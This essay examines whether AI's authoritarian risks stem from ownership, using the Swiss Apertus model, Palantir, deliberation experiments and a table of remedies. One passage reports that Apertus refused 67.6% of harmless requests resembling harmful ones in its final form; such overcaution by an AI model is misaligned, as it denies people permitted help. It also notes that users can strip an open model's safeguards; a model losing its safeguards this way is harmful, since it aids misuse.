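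Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, rejects the charge. After the Democrats' victory in the 2026 midterms, he told Politico that he had been a Democrat all his life and that the company's products were "essentially progressive". Toscano finds this cynical and points out that Palantir already had allies in both political camps, having given money to Democrats and worked with Tom Watson, a former deputy leader of Britain's Labour Party. Karp's party loyalty is a weak answer to a complaint about software, because customers can use the software without sharing his politics.

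Palantir gave a better answer in 2025, after *The New York Times* reported that the company's software was helping the Trump administration combine data on Americans. It said that it was not building a master database and did not collect data to surveil people unlawfully. It also said that its customers own their data and decide how to use it, and that its software lets them restrict who may see a record and log who has looked. This is partly the neutral-tool argument and partly a claim about design. Access controls and logs can catch a police officer who looks up his former wife, but they offer little protection when the head of the agency has ordered the search and nobody outside the agency is allowed to read the log.

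## Can the technology be separated from the companies that own it?

Some critics argue that the harm comes from the people who own a model and decide how to use it, so society should change the owner and can keep the model. This works only if the new owner behaves better and can run, and eventually build, a model worth having.

Readers of Jürgen Geuter's essay argued about this on the Lemmy forum. One of his defenders wrote that a bridge designed to stop buses carrying Black children to school is racist just by standing there. A user called db0 replied that even a racist bridge is useful as a bridge. db0 argued that people should fight the racism and leave the bridge up, and that a pedestrian who crosses it doesn't make the racism worse.

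Someone who runs a downloaded model is like the pedestrian, because neither pays the builder. A chatbot subscriber is more like someone paying a toll that helps to fund the next low bridge, because the subscriber pays the owner every month and may also supply it with training data. db0 seems to accept this difference, and objects to corporate models but not to private use for games or dull chores.

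### Running a model and building one

The blogger at flyingpenguin compares local models with the way the Amish use electricity. The Amish refuse the public grid because it makes them dependent on outsiders, but they don't object to power from their own windmills. This comparison overstates the independence of local models, because a windmill generates electricity while a laptop only runs a model that a large organisation has already made. A charged battery would be a closer comparison, although a model goes out of date rather than running down.

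Running a model takes fairly little hardware. At the usual precision, each weight takes two bytes, so a model with 8 billion weights needs about 16 gigabytes of memory and one with 70 billion needs about 140. Compressing each weight to half a byte makes the model slightly less accurate but cuts these figures to about 4 and 35 gigabytes. The smaller model then fits on an ordinary laptop and the larger on an expensive workstation. An outside developer has already repackaged one Swiss model, as *Apertus 1.5 8B*, for programs that run models on home computers.

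It is easy to argue that a model can be run independently of the company that owns it. But building one takes millions of hours on specialised chips, so the case for separation depends on whether anyone besides a large company can do that.

### A model from two universities

The Swiss AI Initiative, led by the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL with the national supercomputing centre, released the Apertus model in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that they trained it on 15 trillion tokens of openly available text in 1,811 languages, about 40% of it not in English. They removed personal information and anything with a restrictive licence, and used a training method that stops the model from reciting its sources word for word.

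The Swiss team's rule on consent is the most relevant to Geuter, who thinks developers can't build a capable model without overriding the wishes of the people whose work they use. Many websites have a file called robots.txt that lists what automated crawlers may collect. The team left out sites that had refused AI crawlers by January 2025, and applied those refusals to pages collected years earlier. But the rule assumes permission from any site that hasn't refused, and the site's owner controls the file, so someone who posted on a forum in 2015 has no say in it. Geuter could fairly answer that this is much more considerate than scraping everything but still falls short of consent.

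Training the larger model took about 6 million chip-hours on Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano, and about 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026) reports another 9 million chip-hours for the next version, which can also process images and audio. If renting such a chip costs $2–3 an hour, the two versions together used $30–45 million worth of computing, not counting salaries and early experiments. That is less than a third of what the Chinese developer MiniMax spent on research compute in one year. A rich country can easily afford this, and so could a group of large cities.

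Matching the leading companies would cost far more. Alps has 10,752 Nvidia chips, and OpenAI was using about 160 times as much compute at the end of 2025. Other scientists also need the machine. For about two weeks another project required all of it, so the Apertus team could train only in the remaining night and weekend slots. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus community, acknowledges that people disagree about how much of the country's public computing Apertus should get.

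Under the Apache 2.0 licence, anyone may use or change Apertus, or sell products based on it. The team has also published its data, code and intermediate versions. People who lack suitable hardware can try it on a website without logging in, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026).

Pleias, a French start-up, set itself a stricter rule by using only works that are out of copyright or under permissive licences. Its Common Corpus contains about 2 trillion tokens, and the company used it to train models with up to 3 billion weights. The corpus is less than a seventh the size of Apertus's training data, which gives some idea of how much data strict rules on rights can exclude. Pleias is a private company, so carefully sourced data does not depend on public ownership.

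### How far behind is it?

Xu and colleagues tested the larger Apertus 1.5 against other models that anyone can download. OLMo, from an American non-profit institute, and K2, from a university in Abu Dhabi, are fully open like Apertus. Google publishes the weights of Gemma but not its training data. The scores are percentages, measured with the models' optional reasoning mode switched off.

| Test | Apertus 1.5 (70 billion weights) | OLMo 3.1 (32 billion) | K2-V2 (70 billion) | Gemma 4 (31 billion) |
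|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following exact instructions | 87.8 | 86.7 | 31.1 | 90.9 |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 56.4 | 66.0 | 73.3 | 84.8 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 64.0 | 79.6 | 85.8 | 96.4 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 32.1 | 35.3 | 54.2 | 72.1 |
| Questions about Switzerland | 69.8 | 61.4 | 71.2 | 77.8 |

The science test offers four answers to each question, so guessing would score about 25%. Apertus does only slightly better. Gemma beats it on every line with less than half as many weights. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which has adapted Apertus for South-East Asian languages, says that fully open developers have to do without some data. That can't be the whole explanation, because OLMo and K2 are also fully open and do much better at mathematics. However, their developers may have been less strict about opt-outs.

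None of these is among today's leading models. In *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026), an engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that builds on Apertus, estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. The best open-weight models trail the leaders by only about four months. *Apertus 1.5*, by the Zurich digital agency Liip, compares models on questions that people put to the agency's assistant for the city. Apertus 1.5 scored 0.56 on how fully the sources supported each answer, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.84. The two models received different questions, and Liip says the software that finds documents for Apertus still needs adjusting, so the model may not account for the whole gap.

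Apertus is much better at work that few companies would pay for. Romansh, one of Switzerland's four national languages, has roughly 60,000 speakers. Bilingual raters, who didn't know which model had produced each text, gave the smaller Apertus 1.5 an average of 77 out of 100 for translating German into one variety of Romansh. Two other European models scored 3.5 and 0. The raters came from the developers' circle, but favouritism is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

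Apertus is capable by a modest standard, and it was built on different terms from company-owned models. It can translate official letters and search a parliament's records, but it can't replace a leading model for difficult programming or science.

### How much still depends on large companies?

*Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (Widder, Whittaker and West, 2024) argues that publishing a model does little to reduce the power of large companies. Those companies still control most of the computing power, data and development tools. They also gain from openness, because outsiders who work with a company's tools make improvements that the company can build into its own products.

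Apertus is about as open as a model can be, but it still depends on other companies in several ways. It runs on Nvidia's chips, and the team trained it with an adapted version of Nvidia's software. People download it from the American company Hugging Face. The team also used Qwen, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, to give feedback on the smaller Apertus 1.5's answers while training it to follow its charter, a published statement of the principles that should guide those answers. Xu and colleagues had also tried letting Apertus judge itself. That fitted the charter better but made the model slightly worse at mathematics, so they chose Qwen.

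These kinds of dependence carry different risks. Nvidia can't change Apertus's answers about Taiwan, but a bias in Qwen's judgements could have affected them. The team published its method, so outsiders can at least look for such a bias, which they can't do with a closed model.

Dependence on chips matters more for future versions of Apertus than for the current one, and governments as well as companies can restrict the supply. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped exports of advanced chips to many countries, including Switzerland. The Trump administration dropped it before it took effect. A similar rule could stop Switzerland from building a successor to Alps, but it would not affect the copies of Apertus that people already have.

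Published information can also be unclear. AIAL, a research group in Dublin, grades developers' public summaries of their training data, and it gave the first Apertus an A for transparency. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) gives the general information in the new version's summary only 48 out of 100 for clarity.

### Would a public owner behave better?

Dan McQuillan's objection to a European "sovereign AI" also applies to Apertus, since a public owner can use a model to sort people too. The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate administrative documents, and Ibrahim reports that the canton's migration office benefits most. This use looks harmless for now, and a good translation may save an applicant from a misunderstanding. But a migration office is the kind of bureaucracy that worries McQuillan, and it could later use the same model to rank applicants.

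Even so, public ownership makes some practical difference. The canton can keep personal documents on its own computers, no supplier can alter the model overnight, and the cantonal parliament can ask what officials use it for. These gains in accountability depend on the parliament asking questions, and a canton would get most of them by running any open-weight model itself.

K2 is also fully open and comes from a government-backed university, but the government is Abu Dhabi's, which is run by hereditary rulers, so a model's owner can receive public money and publish its data without being answerable to the public.

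Chinese and Swiss work on small languages supports a similar point. Romansh, Uyghur and Tibetan have too few speakers to interest most companies, so in both countries the state paid for the work. The Swiss project has produced a translator, while the Chinese laboratory's stated aim is to monitor public opinion. The technical problem is much the same, so the difference is in what each government wants and what its citizens can stop it from doing. This is evidence against the essence claim, but also against the view that taking models away from companies is enough.

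### Copies that nobody can recall

Publishing a model also makes it available to governments that its makers would never choose to help. Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so Hernández-Cano and colleagues filtered Apertus's training data beforehand, and left whoever deploys the model to guard against users who try to trick it. Anyone who downloads Apertus must agree to an acceptable-use policy, but this is unlikely to deter an authoritarian government.

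Because the intermediate versions are also public, a historian who finds the final version too cautious can download an earlier one, and a propagandist can do the same. Xu and colleagues tested the larger model on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. It refused 2.9% of them after the first stage of post-training and 67.6% in its final form, although a model might reasonably refuse some of the requests in the test.

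How much this helps a police state depends on what it already has. Chinese police bureaus use DeepSeek, and a weaker Swiss model would add little to their work in Chinese. It might help more with small languages. Hernández-Cano and colleagues themselves warn that a model with so many languages could support influence operations in languages that have had little attention so far. FineWeb-2, the collection of web text they used, includes Uyghur and Tibetan. A closed model could also be used in these ways, but its owner could cut off a customer it caught.

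### Do citizens get useful tools too?

One of the best-known experiments on AI and democracy came from Google DeepMind. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) asked small groups in Britain to write down their opinions on a political question. A language model drafted several statements that the whole group might accept, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system presented the statements with the highest predicted rankings. The group chose one, its members criticised it, and the system then revised it.

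People preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and found them clearer and less biased. Group members' views often moved closer together afterwards, and the statements took account of minority views. The full study involved 5,734 people and included a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public. The human mediators were other participants, so a trained mediator might have done better. The groups also had no real decisions to make, and compromise is easier when nobody could lose money or a local school as a result.

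A government could also use the DeepMind system's method to find a statement that people will accept, whether or not accepting it is in their interest. Hackenburg and colleagues used a similar method to make chatbots more persuasive, by having a second model predict which reply would work best.

A larger exercise followed in early 2025 in Bowling Green, Kentucky, with the help of Jigsaw, another part of Google. Almost 8,000 residents proposed ideas for the area's next 25 years and cast more than a million votes on each other's proposals. A language model then summarised the results. The method differed from DeepMind's, and local leaders were free to ignore the results, but few public meetings involve so many people.

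Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2025) collect further cases in *Rewiring Democracy*. Takahiro Anno, a software engineer, ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024 with an AI avatar that answered about 8,600 questions from voters. He came fifth, and the next year he won a seat in Japan's upper house. In California, the non-profit newsroom CalMatters uses AI to search legislators' speeches, votes and donations for oddities, such as a change of position after a large contribution. Brazil's courts use AI to work through their backlog, but lawyers also use it to file more cases, which may offset some of the gain.

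These cases show that such uses are possible, but Schneier and Sanders chose them for that purpose, so they can't show how common such uses are. Most of them also depend on commercial models. An exception is a tool that the small Basel news site Bajour has built on Apertus, a public model. According to EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026), Bajour's journalists use it to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts and compare what politicians said with what they later did. This example fits the separation argument, because a public model is helping journalists hold the powerful to account.

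Such projects are small by number of users or deployments, but these counts can understate their influence. One story by a newsroom of ten people, for example, might bring down a minister. Lavrovsky knows of at least 70 outside deployments of Apertus, and its 4 million downloads are a poor measure of how many people use it. By comparison, ChatGPT has more than a billion users, and the US immigration agency can combine records on millions of people.

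They also leave out ordinary use of commercial chatbots, which is probably the largest benefit to citizens. A tenant who asks one to explain an eviction notice gains some power against her landlord, and millions of people may do something similar every week. Nobody has added up these gains and compared them with what governments gain from the same models. Citizens get these benefits mostly from the companies that critics want to replace, so a remedy that made chatbots much worse or more expensive would hurt people with little power.

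### What does each remedy assume?

The proposed remedies rest on different views of where the harm comes from.

| Remedy | What it presupposes | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Abolition | The essence claim, or a tilt that no owner or law could correct | Every government that might build models |
| Public ownership | The tilt claim, with private ownership as the cause | A government that voters can remove |
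| Worker control | The tilt claim, with employers gaining most | Unions and legislators |
| Antitrust | The tilt claim, with concentration as the cause | Competition authorities and courts |
| Limits on state data | Only the use claim | Legislators, and officials who obey them |
| Institutional reform | The use claim or the tilt claim, with weak institutions as the cause | The institutions themselves |

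Anyone who believes that generative AI is inherently authoritarian, and so unsafe under any owner, should consistently favour abolishing it. But no government can collect all the copies that people have already downloaded, and those who obey a ban would give up their models first. It is more practical to stop new models from being built, because training the largest ones takes huge data centres that are hard to hide. McQuillan's plan for local assemblies to block data centres therefore makes more sense than a ban on use, though a country that stopped alone would still face governments that kept building models.

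Public ownership is a good remedy for unaccountable companies, but it works poorly when the government is unaccountable. It can mean building a public model, such as Apertus, or nationalising the large developers. Apertus gives people another choice but doesn't change OpenAI or Palantir, so it can't stop an agency from buying their products. Nationalisation would change who controls the leading models. In the United States, it would have put Claude under the same government that tried to punish Anthropic for its limits on surveillance and weapons.

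The post on flyingpenguin proposes combining public compute with worker control over how models are used. Worker control has had some success. After striking in 2023, Hollywood's screenwriters won a contract that stops studios from requiring them to use AI or crediting it as a writer. Worker control might also have helped at the Department of Veterans Affairs, where hospital staff had information the model lacked about what the contracts were for. It offers much less to people outside the workplace, such as a benefit claimant or a migrant facing deportation. The staff of a surveillance agency may also want better tools for watching people.

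Antitrust law could lower prices and make it harder for one owner to influence what most of the public reads. It would do less to limit state power. Chinese developers compete with one another, but all of them must still follow the censorship rules. In the United States, competition helped the Pentagon replace Claude. Critics therefore have more reason to support breaking up companies if they mainly fear owners such as Elon Musk than if they mainly fear the police.

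The case for limiting the personal data governments can obtain rests on the weakest assumption, that some governments use AI to watch people. This is well documented, and supporters need not believe anything about the nature of AI. Such limits also work whichever model an agency uses. In April 2024 the US House of Representatives passed a bill to stop police and intelligence agencies from buying personal data instead of seeking a court's permission, but it never became law. Such a law would leave less data for language models to search. It would not affect propaganda or slanted chatbots, and it depends on officials obeying judges.

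In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) urge institutional reform, rejecting both the expectation that superintelligence will remake society and the defence of the status quo. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but favour reform because they think changes in people and organisations will do more to determine how fast AI's effects arrive. They also call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. In the cases here, this could mean a right to written reasons when a model contributes to a decision about someone's benefits, or outside inspectors who may read the logs of a police database.

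Their approach suits a world in which no one can withdraw a released model and new ones appear every few months, because a right of appeal is useful whichever model an agency has bought. Its weakness is that a new inspectorate may need years to hire staff and win its first court case, while DOGE gave itself a month to review a whole department's contracts. The officials who would have to create the inspectorate are also often the ones it would inspect.
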